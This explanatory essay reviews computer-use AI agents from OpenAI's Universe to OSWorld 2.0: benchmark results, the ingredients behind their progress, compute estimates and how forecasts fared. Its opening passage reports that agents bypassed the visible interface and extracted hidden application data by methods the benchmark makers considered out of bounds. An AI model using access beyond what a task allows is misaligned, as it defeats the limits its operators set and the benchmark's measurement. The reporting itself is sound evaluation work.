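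In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, XLANG Lab found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Those counts cover only methods that XLANG Lab considered aggressive or out of bounds, so they leave out ordinary scripts. Steelman Labs writes that agents bypassed "most tasks", which is more than XLANG Lab found. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on those and 37% on the graphical interface, and it completed more tasks. The two models differ in many other ways, but this comparison provides no evidence that avoiding the screen produces high scores.

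### What goes wrong step by step

*OSWorld-Pro*, a separate benchmark by NVIDIA researchers Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests Steelman Labs' explanation more directly. It scores how agents work as well as what they achieve. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. To copy a figure from a document into a chart, for example, an agent has to open the document before it can find the figure.

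People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps in recorded attempts. The researchers used these labels to choose a language model as a judge. The most accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly judged whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It then judged all the agents and ranked itself below four Claude models.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed, and how often its actions made progress towards a subgoal.

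| Model | Tasks completed | Useful clicks | Useful drags and pointer moves | Useful keyboard actions | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 21.2 |

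The best models now click accurately. Some of their unhelpful clicks hit the intended target but were the wrong action, so they miss less often than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely clicked in the wrong place, while MiniMax M3 often did. The best models are worse at dragging, as Steelman Labs would expect. But Claude Opus 4.7 completed almost as many tasks as Opus 4.8 despite being much worse at dragging, so dragging was not a major obstacle in these tasks. OSWorld-Pro provides little evidence about moving screens, where Steelman Labs' case is strongest.

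Checking only the result can hide a lot of wasted effort. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal and still completed every subgoal. Models also differed in how quickly they gave up on impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that does not exist. Claude Opus 5 gave up after an average of 9.5 steps, and Claude Sonnet 5 after 39.8.

Wang and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 5's 75.7% on OSWorld 2.0 with its 83.4% on the first OSWorld. The gap is hard to interpret because the tasks and grading both differ. The gap was much larger for MiniMax M3, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on OSWorld 2.0, so its high score on short tasks was a poor guide to its performance on longer ones.

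The formula $p^n$ helps connect these results with OSWorld 2.0. To complete 75.7% of tasks with nine subgoals each, an agent must complete about 97% of the subgoals it reaches. At the same rate, it would complete a task four times as long only about a third of the time. An agent can therefore be reliable at each stage and still fail most jobs that take hours.

### Whether the 2016 goal has been reached

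OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "the world's best computer use model". Greg Brockman, who had presented Universe to journalists in 2016, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Franzen says Astra is designed to navigate software much as a person does, without a special connection to each application. That is very close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe.

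For short tasks, the goal has largely been met. OSWorld-Pro partly tests Sutskever's hope that an agent could cope with unfamiliar software, because 79 of its tasks run on versions of Linux and desktop designs that are probably rare in training data. Claude Opus 5 completed 74.7% of them, compared with 81.2% of tasks in less common applications on an ordinary desktop. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar desktops, at 78.5% compared with 76.1%. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, an open model from Alibaba, completed 66.7% of the tasks on the ordinary desktop but only 32.9% on the unfamiliar ones, so it is still mostly the strongest models that can cope with unfamiliar desktops.

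The use of code weakens the claim less than it might seem to. Using the screen and keyboard was attractive in 2016 because programmers didn't have to connect the agent to each program. An agent that discovers a website's API for itself also spares them that work, though it doesn't show that an agent can do everything through the screen.

Computer-control agents are still some way from Sutskever's larger ambition of an AI that can solve any problem. The best agents leave more than half of OSWorld 2.0's workflows unfinished, often because they miss a message or forget a number.

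## Which missing ingredients explain the failure and the return

The people who built these agents disagree about why the idea took so long to work. OpenAI blamed Universe's slow and unreliable environments. DeepMind's researchers blamed a shortage of demonstrations, Karpathy blamed sparse reward and the lack of a pretrained language model, and Chu credited the later success to scale. Weak vision and a lack of written reasoning may also explain the delay. A missing ingredient is a convincing explanation if the failed agents lacked it, the successful ones had it, and no agent succeeded without it.

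The table lists the main cases. Its compute column roughly ranks them by how much computation their training took, including any pretraining. "Low" is about what World of Bits used, "high" is what training a large language model takes, and "medium" is anything in between.

| Case | Reliable environments | Frequent reward | Demonstrations | Pretraining | Input | Compute | Written reasoning | Result |
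|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe, 2016 | no | in some games | few | none | screen | low | no | learned single games |
| World of Bits, 2017 | mostly | no | 17 hours | none | screen, with text matching | low | no | 35% of human success on MiniWoB |
| Sonic levels, 2018 | yes | yes | none | none | screen | low | no | weak transfer to new levels |
| Guided exploration, 2018 | yes | no | about 10 per task | none | page code | low | no | near-perfect on many MiniWoB tasks |
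| DeepMind's web agent, 2022 | mostly | no | 6,300 hours | none | screen and page code | medium | no | human level on MiniWoB |
| Minecraft agent, 2022 | yes | yes | 70,000 hours of labelled video | the same video | screen | medium | no | sometimes makes a diamond pickaxe |
| Fine-tuned T5, 2022 | not needed | not used | 12,000 | text | page code | medium | no | about half of MiniWoB |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | not needed | not used | about 100 | text | page code | high | yes | human level on MiniWoB |
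| Pix2Act, 2023 | yes | no | about 1 million | web screenshots | screen | medium | no | human level on 59 MiniWoB tasks |
| OpenAI's CUA, 2025 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | text and images | screen | high | yes | 38% of OSWorld |
| UI-TARS-2, 2025 | mostly | mostly no | many | text and images | screen | high | yes | 47.5% of OSWorld |
| FDM-1, 2026 | not needed | not used | 40,000 hours, plus labelled video | video and transcripts | screen | not disclosed | no | no public score |

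### Environments and sparse reward

Bad environments explain little beyond Universe's failure, and fixing them in Gym Retro had not produced a general agent. DeepMind's web agent succeeded even though MiniWoB runs in real time and the agent's lag differed from the human demonstrators' lag. Humphreys and colleagues found that this mismatch hardly mattered because most of the tasks do not depend on timing. They got their best results after deleting idle moments from the recordings, which distorted the timing further.

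Environments were still unreliable when computer control returned. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Chu said websites went down during the training of ChatGPT agent and his team kept hitting capacity limits. His colleague Edward Sun said training sometimes failed. Unreliable environments make research slower and more expensive, but they did not prevent success in 2025.

Sparse reward is a more serious candidate. Karpathy told Patel that an agent pressing keys and clicking more or less at random would "burn a forest computing" and never get started. He connected this with a second deficiency, the missing "power of representation in the neural network". A representation is the internal description that a network computes from its input. A good one might encode that a grey rectangle is a button labelled "Search" and that pressing it submits the form. The World of Bits network had to learn its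 representation from 17 hours of demonstrations and whatever rewards it happened to earn. Karpathy concluded that developers have to train the language model first and the agent afterwards.

Reward was still sparse when the agents succeeded. ChatGPT agent learned from rewards for finished tasks, and Sun said that his team could reliably improve the model on any task whose result they could grade. The Sonic agents, by contrast, received frequent rewards and still failed to learn the game in general. Sparse reward is therefore best understood as a condition that prevents an agent from learning when its starting policy is weak. By 2025, the starting policy succeeded often enough to learn from a reward at the end of a task.

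Karpathy also calls the field's years of work on games "a misstep". He had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, and he wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. His own project used web pages for this reason, but it failed too, because realistic tasks could not make up for the lack of a good starting policy.

### Demonstrations, language and vision

Humphreys and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a single cause. They made the 2017 training method work with far more data and called the number of demonstrations "the primary missing factor".

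But other agents scored high on MiniWoB with few or no demonstrations. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) describes QWeb, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on smaller instructions generated for practice. Without human demonstrations, it succeeded every time on several difficult tasks, with forms of up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. Like the guided-exploration agent, it acted on elements of the page code instead of screen positions. The prompted language models needed only about a hundred demonstrations.

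Demonstrations, page code and pretraining can partly replace one another because each raises the probability $p$ that the policy's next action is right. The chance of completing a task of $n$ actions rises with $p^n$. A recording of somebody logging in raises $p$ for that task. Page code raises $p$ by reducing a million screen positions to a few dozen labelled elements. Pretraining raises $p$ even for tasks that nobody has recorded.

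This also explains why researchers who changed different ingredients could each conclude that theirs was the missing one. DeepMind used no pretraining and found that demonstrations were decisive. Gur and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations close to the 2017 level and found that pretraining had a large effect. Both results are sound under the conditions each team tested.

Weak vision held back the World of Bits agent, which could hardly read. Page code alone fixed its failures at clicking named colours and links, and DeepMind's agent lost three quarters of its performance without page code. But good input did not make an agent competent on real software. In the first OSWorld tests, GPT-4 had an accurate text list of what was on the screen and completed only 12% of the tasks. Even with perfectly accurate text, the untrained model in Xu and Wang's phone experiment did little better,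 at 21%.

Pretraining has not made demonstrations unnecessary on real software either. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) says the lack of large-scale, high-quality training data limits progress, and describes existing collections as narrow and expensive to label. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the breakthroughs in turning vision-language models into computer-control agents to human-labelled data, and says these agents often struggle with new and specialised software, for which such data is scarce. Both groups were introducing ways to train agents without human labels, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, ByteDance's effort to record annotators on their own computers suggests that it had the same problem.

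### Yao's case for priors and written reasoning

*The Second Half* (Yao, 2025) offers a broader explanation. Yao had built an early agent on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the prior. In his account, researchers spent decades on algorithms and treated the other two as fixed. OpenAI then recognized the importance of environments and built Gym, Universe and World of Bits. It planned to turn the digital world into environments and solve them with clever algorithms. Yao argues that the plan failed because agents still lacked a prior and had to learn from scratch. Language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning, later supplied that prior.

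The history of the algorithms supports him. OpenAI used PPO on the Sonic levels in 2018, and ByteDance used a modified version of it for UI-TARS-2 in 2025. The later agent was far more general, although the learning rule had changed little.

Yao overstates his case when he writes that "no one paid any attention to priors". The World of Bits team cloned human demonstrations to get a better starting policy, and OpenAI hoped that practice in many Universe environments would prepare an agent for new ones. Both projects were looking for a prior in the tasks themselves, but the tasks supplied too little data, far less than the text of the web.

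His second claim is that pretraining was not enough without written reasoning. His GPT-2 agent played text-based games, in which the player types commands such as "open chest 3 with key". It needed millions of practice steps to improve at one game, and the skill did not carry over to the next. He argues that people do better on a new game because they can think before they act. For example, they can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, so they should look in the locked chests.

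In the standard theory, adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions should make learning harder. Yao gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average. If somebody adds $k$ empty boxes, the average value falls to

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{k+2}$$

which approaches zero as $k$ grows. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because there is no limit to their number and none of them changes the game. For an agent that starts from scratch, they are a waste of time. A pretrained model, however, has read many examples of thoughts that led to good decisions, so it can pick useful ones. Reasoning then lets it apply what it learned from text to a situation that looks nothing like text. Yao admits that this is an intuition he cannot yet explain fully.

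It is plausible that written reasoning was a missing ingredient, but the evidence is weaker than for pretraining. GPT-2 was a small model by later standards, so the agent built on it may have failed to transfer because its prior was poor. On MiniWoB, DeepMind's agent and Pix2Act reached human-level scores without writing down any reasoning, and Pix2Act's pretraining also helped it on unfamiliar tasks. Written reasoning is probably more valuable on long tasks, where an agent must keep track of its progress and notice mistakes. CUA and UI-TARS-2 both use it, but they differ from the earlier agents in almost every other way.

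### How much more computing power

A rough calculation gives a much larger increase in computing power since World of Bits than Chu's guess of 100,000-fold.

The World of Bits team trained agents for a million steps on each of about 100 tasks, or $10^8$ screens in all. Suppose that its small network needed 100 million arithmetic operations to process one screen, and three times as many to learn from it. Reinforcement learning then took

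$$10^8 \times 3 \times 10^8 = 3 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. The demonstrations contained about 730,000 screens at 12 per second, and going through them 100 times would add another $2 \times 10^{16}$. Rounding up generously gives $10^{17}$.

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Patel mentioned the figures for Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters in one version and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining it therefore took about

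$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or 60 million times as many as World of Bits. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and a leading model of 2026 has probably used more. The weakest assumption is the size of the 2017 network, but if it was ten times as expensive to run, the ratio is still 6 million. Chu said that he did not know the real multiplier, and he may have had a larger early project in mind.

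DeepMind's web agent shows that the small tasks required only a small fraction of this increase. Its main network had eight layers, each 512 numbers wide, which implies about 25 million parameters. The network processed around 200 items per frame, mostly patches of the screenshot. Including the image network, learning from one frame took about 40 billion operations, so learning from 2 billion frames took about $10^{20}$. That is 1,000 times the World of Bits figure but only 1/60,000 of the Llama 3 figure.

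These estimates also indicate what training was feasible in 2017. A good graphics card of the time could perform about 10 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, the World of Bits training would have taken one card about nine hours. DeepMind's training would have taken 100 cards four days, and OpenAI could have done it with the demonstrations. Training Llama 3 would have taken 10,000 cards almost seven years.

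A shortage of compute explains why nobody in 2017 could start from a modern base model, but not why World of Bits scored so low on small tasks. More compute also helps only if the model has enough to learn from. The Sonic agents, for example, soon stopped improving on new levels, even with more practice on the old ones. Pretraining let developers use vastly more compute productively because there was enough text to learn from. On this view, Chu's explanation and Karpathy's mostly describe the same change.

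Reinforcement learning needed much less data than pretraining. Isa Fulford told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's reinforcement learning data was "minuscule" by comparison.

### Whether the idea was a decade early

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and invented PPO, called Universe a deeply correct idea that came perhaps a decade too soon, in a December 2025 interview summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He said the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise. Joint training on many environments is now common practice, so he is right about the idea. His timing also fits, since useful agents arrived eight to ten years after Universe.

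Saying that these agents came "too early" explains their failure only if we also say what had to be developed first. Schulman's two complaints, an unwieldy system and a failure to generalise, point to different missing ingredients. Better engineering could have fixed the unwieldy system within a year or two, and in Gym Retro it largely did. The failure to generalise lasted until developers had pretrained models.

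According to TeamDay, he also said that a few people with full hindsight could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. GPT-3.5 was enough for Kim and colleagues' MiniWoB agent, so if he is right, a similar agent might have existed before 2020 and the wait was partly avoidable.

TeamDay goes too far in inferring from Schulman's remark that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute. His example, nanoGPT, is a short program that one person wrote and runs on a single machine, but it reproduces GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3.5, on 300 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that would have taken about four months on 10,000 graphics cards from 2017. Schulman's estimate is realistic only if hindsight would also have let developers train with far less compute, for example by showing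 which data to use and how to train a smaller model for longer. That is possible, since later small models have matched much larger early ones.

### The case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects imitating people as the right foundation. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel put to him the view that language models provide a good prior because they get some answers right and experience can then improve them. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about what is true or what works, which experience can prove wrong, whereas a language model learns what a person would say next. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so no action counts as right and its supposed knowledge isn't about anything.

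Sutton also argued that infants and squirrels learn by trying things and seeing what happens, without being shown the correct movement. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he wrote that methods built on human knowledge tend to do well at first, then lose to methods that improve with more computation. He expects agents that learn from experience to overtake language models in the same way. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice it always had been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

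The computer-control results count against the first argument. Lai and colleagues' language model completed 15% of OSWorld's tasks before they trained it further. It had learned to predict text, but its predictions included enough correct actions for reinforcement learning to build on. The task's verifier then supplied the goal and the standard of correctness that Sutton says are missing. This process works whether or not the model's starting point counts as "knowledge".

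Sutton's historical argument is harder to assess because it concerns the long run. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) states it in a form that fits the record better. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement-learning agents mastered simulated problems with clear rewards but never succeeded at open-ended problems in the real world. Training on human data then made AI general, but they argue that AI lost the ability to discover things people don't know. An agent that only imitates human thinking also inherits its errors, so one that had learned from the people of 5,000 years ago might explain physics by spirits.

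"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as its main example of the next stage of AI, in which systems learn mostly from their own experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work and generated 100 million more through practice. The paper also cites the first computer-control agents as a sign of the change, since they can act and see the consequences. But AlphaProof and these agents both started from human data, so the examples support learning mostly from experience after a human start, which is close to what Karpathy recommends.

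Sutton has since described the conflict as avoidable. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He calls language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they made good use of enormous computation, and a negative one because the supply of human text will eventually limit them.

In the same interview, Sutton and his co-founder Javed object to training on artificial data and simulators. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it, and that engineers have to find and repair each mismatch. AI agents now do much of that work in systems such as CUA-Gym and WebAnything, which weakens the point about engineers. The point about complexity still has some support, since WebAnything's copies failed more than a third of their functional tests and CUA-Gym's models improved much less on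 WebArena than on OSWorld.

Silver is now testing the stronger position, that an agent can do without a human prior. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* that he had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. His investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is supposed to discover even language for itself, and Silver expects strong evidence within a year, according to a podcast listing for Sequoia Capital. Success would show that a human prior is unnecessary in principle. Universe tried something similar with far less computing power, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether Silver's agent will work.

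### Necessary, sufficient or cheapest

Pretraining was not necessary on small web tasks. QWeb, guided exploration and DeepMind's agent all worked without it, though each had access to page code. In Minecraft, the agent that started from random weights got almost nowhere and the pretrained one succeeded, but its pretraining came from video, not written language. On realistic desktop software, every agent with a good public score began with a pretrained model that had learned from text. This makes it likely that pretraining was necessary in practice, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because none of these projects reports a serious attempt from random weights with the machines, tasks and verifiers of 2025.

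Pretraining alone was not enough. The original GPT-3 did poorly on MiniWoB, and even GPT-4 failed at most OSWorld tasks. The successful agents added some mix of instruction-following training, recordings of computer use, written reasoning and practice. ComputerRL tripled its starting model's score with training of this kind.

Whether pretraining was the cheapest route depends on how many tasks an agent has to learn. At Baker and colleagues' estimate of $2,000 per 100 hours of recordings, DeepMind's demonstrations cost about $126,000, or $1,200 per MiniWoB task. Pretraining a model like Llama 3 would cost around $9 million, if a modern chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. For MiniWoB's 104 tasks alone, pretraining a model from scratch would cost about 70 times as much as the demonstrations.

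Recording demonstrations would cost about as much as pretraining at roughly 7,000 small tasks. People do far more than 7,000 different things with computers, and most take longer than a MiniWoB task, which makes them more expensive to demonstrate. Transfer between tasks would lower the cost of demonstrations, but recording all the tasks would still soon cost more than pretraining. The developer of an agent also seldom has to pay for pretraining separately, because companies already train language models for conversation, programming and much else, and an agent can start from the same model. For general computer use, the claim about pretraining that the cases support best is that it costs less than recording demonstrations of every task.

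The ingredients arrived together, which weakens all of these judgements. Between 2017 and 2024, developers gained larger networks, pretrained language and image models, training to follow instructions, written reasoning, and thousands of virtual machines. Growing compute made most of these possible, and commercial developers adopted them together without publishing what each one added. The controlled comparisons come mainly from MiniWoB, Minecraft and other small settings. They show that pretraining can have a large effect, but they cannot show how much each ingredient contributed to CUA's 38.1% on OSWorld.

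It would help a great deal to repeat CUA-Gym's reinforcement learning on a network of the same size with random weights, and on a range of weaker pretrained models. The random network would probably never complete a task and so would learn nothing, which gives developers little reason to pay for that test. The weaker models would be more informative because they could show how good a pretrained model has to be before reinforcement learning begins to work.

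## How forecasts of computer-use agents have fared

OpenAI put no date on its 2016 hopes for a general agent, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Since late 2024, forecasters have made predictions with dates, and several of the dates have passed. Some are about scores on OSWorld, and others are about work that a person might hand over to an agent, such as filing a tax return.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

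The largest forecasting exercise was a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to predict where several measures of AI, including OSWorld, would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The forecasting site Metaculus also ran the OSWorld question, as *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024).

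In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop that included target scores for OSWorld. The project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

In May 2025, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed computer use with Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* A few days later, Patel (2025) described their forecast and offered his own in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Karpathy made his prediction in an interview with Patel in October 2025.

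In the table, "too early" means that the forecaster expected a result before it happened.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | Best OSWorld score of 60% by the end of 2025 (median answer) | 72.6% | Too late |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld in August 2025 | 61.4% on 29 September, 69.9% on 3 October | Too early by one or two months |
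| AI 2027, April 2025 | 80% in December 2025, for models still inside the companies | Best public score 72.6%; above 80% by mid-2026 | Probably too early |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Agents sold as personal assistants in mid-2025 "struggle to get widespread usage" | They struggled, according to the AI Futures Project | About right |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | 72.3% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 (median) | 72.6% | About right |
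| Douglas and Bricken, 2025 | Reliable computer use by the end of 2026, including a complete tax return | In early December 2026, the best agents complete less than half of OSWorld 2.0 | Too early, barring a surprise in the last weeks |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Date not reached | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like an employee or intern | Date not reached | Open |

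### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The median forecaster in AI Digest's survey expected the best OSWorld score to rise by about 36 points, from 24.5% to 60%, but it rose by 48. Optimists had seen the tasks as engineering problems that time and effort would solve. Pessimists thought the tasks required skill with images, which language models often lacked. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, which few people knew at the time. The pessimists could therefore have underestimated the score even if they were right about the models' skill with images.

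The median forecast was 6, 13 or 16 points too low, depending on which score is counted as the outcome. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, while the maker of OSAgent had reported 76.3% in October. XLANG Lab had also revised most of the tasks in July, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a test that changed during the year.

They did at least allow for a lot of uncertainty. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 86% of these ranges did contain it. (Epoch AI may have calculated this before the correction.)

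The same people predicted almost exactly the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their predictions were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, and 7 points too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later.

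Metaculus forecasters came within half a percentage point of the OSWorld outcome, but they had an easier job because by June 2025 they had only six months left to predict and OpenAI's CUA had already scored 38.1%. Some of their accuracy was luck, since only 11 people took part and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the score would fall outside the range from 63% to 82%.

AI 2027's forecast for OSWorld was slightly too optimistic. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, the predictions for August 2025 came true weeks late. Agent S3, a framework from Simular, scored 69.9% by using GPT-5 and picking the best of ten attempts. This method is legitimate on a benchmark, but it wouldn't work for a task like booking a flight, where each successful attempt makes a real booking.

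The AI Futures Project grades its numerical predictions by pace. A pace of 1 means a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means the change took twice as long. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65, so a year of predicted progress took around 18 months. A similar calculation for OSWorld gives a pace between 0.67 and 0.83, because Agent S3 passed 65% six months after the scenario came out, and the predicted time was four to five months.

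Even this kind of grading involves choices, such as how to weight the predictions. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the average pace from about 0.65 to 0.75. A mistake in a published graph made a larger difference. Progress in the length of coding tasks was a third slower than the curve on the graph, but slightly faster than the curve it should have shown, a central trajectory from the project's own model.

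### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no ceiling, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself usually works several times faster than that person.

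METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's horizon, the probability of success is

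$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. A model then completes half of the tasks of length $h$, 35% of those twice as long and 80% of those a fifth as long. The formula $p^n$ would give only 25% for tasks twice as long, so METR's curve is kinder to models on long tasks.

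An agent that succeeds half the time overall can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals lack the background knowledge of somebody who already works on a project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

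To project the trend, a forecaster needs a starting point $h_0$ and a doubling time $d$. After $m$ months the horizon is

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{\,m/d}$$

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) supplied both a starting horizon and a growth rate. In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 2.9 doublings and a horizon of 6 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 5 doublings and 27 hours.

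*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, in which the best public models reach a horizon of up to 27 hours and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The faster projection was almost exactly right, while the slower one was too low by a factor of more than four. The faster projection's match is less precise than it looks, because METR measured the new figure on harder tasks and because starting from one hour instead of 50 minutes would have raised the projection to 32 hours.

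It was hard to choose between the slower trend, which had six years of data behind it, and the faster one, which had little more than a year. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) shows that this was hard even for someone who follows the subject closely. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up.

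In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that her forecast had been much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. Her original forecast was close to the November figure, which suggests that the revision was a mistake. This is provisional, because her revised forecast concerned tasks like those in METR's old set, which had become too easy to give reliable results above 16 hours.

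The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5.3 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 30 hours by November. One noisy measurement may have moved Cotra's forecast too far.

### The same trend applied to computer use

These horizons are a poor guide to how well agents operate a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine benchmarks and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, mathematics and science questions. In March 2025 the horizons were roughly 2 minutes and 100 minutes, a ratio of about 50. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, so METR described the domain as about two years behind. That estimate fits the ratio of 50, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.

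METR acknowledged that these estimates were weak. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't measure how success fell with task length and instead assumed the value of $\beta$ from its software tasks. It also didn't know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

A 2-minute time horizon in March 2025 would grow to 64 minutes by November 2026 if it doubled every four months, or to about 15 minutes if it doubled every seven. OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough check of these projections. Its median workflow takes a person 96 minutes, and Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the workflows in one run and 31.4% in another. If we treat every workflow as taking 96 minutes, these results correspond to horizons of 74 and 39 minutes on METR's curve.

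The time horizon for computer use seems to have grown about as fast as the one for software since 2025, but it is still about 20 to 40 times shorter. The calculation is crude because some short workflows in OSWorld 2.0 were very hard, so length predicts difficulty less well there than on METR's tasks. But even the worse of the two runs fits the slower trend poorly.

### Forecasts of useful work

Douglas and Bricken had a demanding idea of reliable computer use. As Patel describes it, a user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search e-mails, Amazon orders and Slack messages for receipts. It would write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the tax form.

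Douglas was optimistic. He told Patel that in papers from 2017, learning curves stayed flat for a long time while agents worked out the basic mechanics of their world, but that language models skip most of that phase because they can already do some of the task. He said he had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by then, but called the delay "a sort of temporary lapse".

He was right about short tasks. The tax forecast was wrong because it specified "reliable" performance. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 is like a small tax return, and agents that gathered most of the evidence for it still got details wrong. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 74 minutes reaches 90% success only on tasks that take a person less than about six minutes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% on tasks of the same length requires 3.7 doublings of the horizon, or about 15 months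 at four months per doubling.

Douglas did better with software. In May 2025, he predicted that within a year, agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. METR's February 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 met that forecast within the year, even allowing for the estimate's wide error range. Douglas had said software would come first because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward.

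Patel gave three reasons for betting against the tax forecast:

- **Long attempts.** An agent may have to do two hours' worth of work before anybody can check the result, and processing images makes each attempt more expensive.
- **Little data.** The web contains a vast amount of text but no comparable collection of recorded computer use.
- **Slow development of ideas.** Training models on checkable mathematics and coding problems seems simple in hindsight, yet by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

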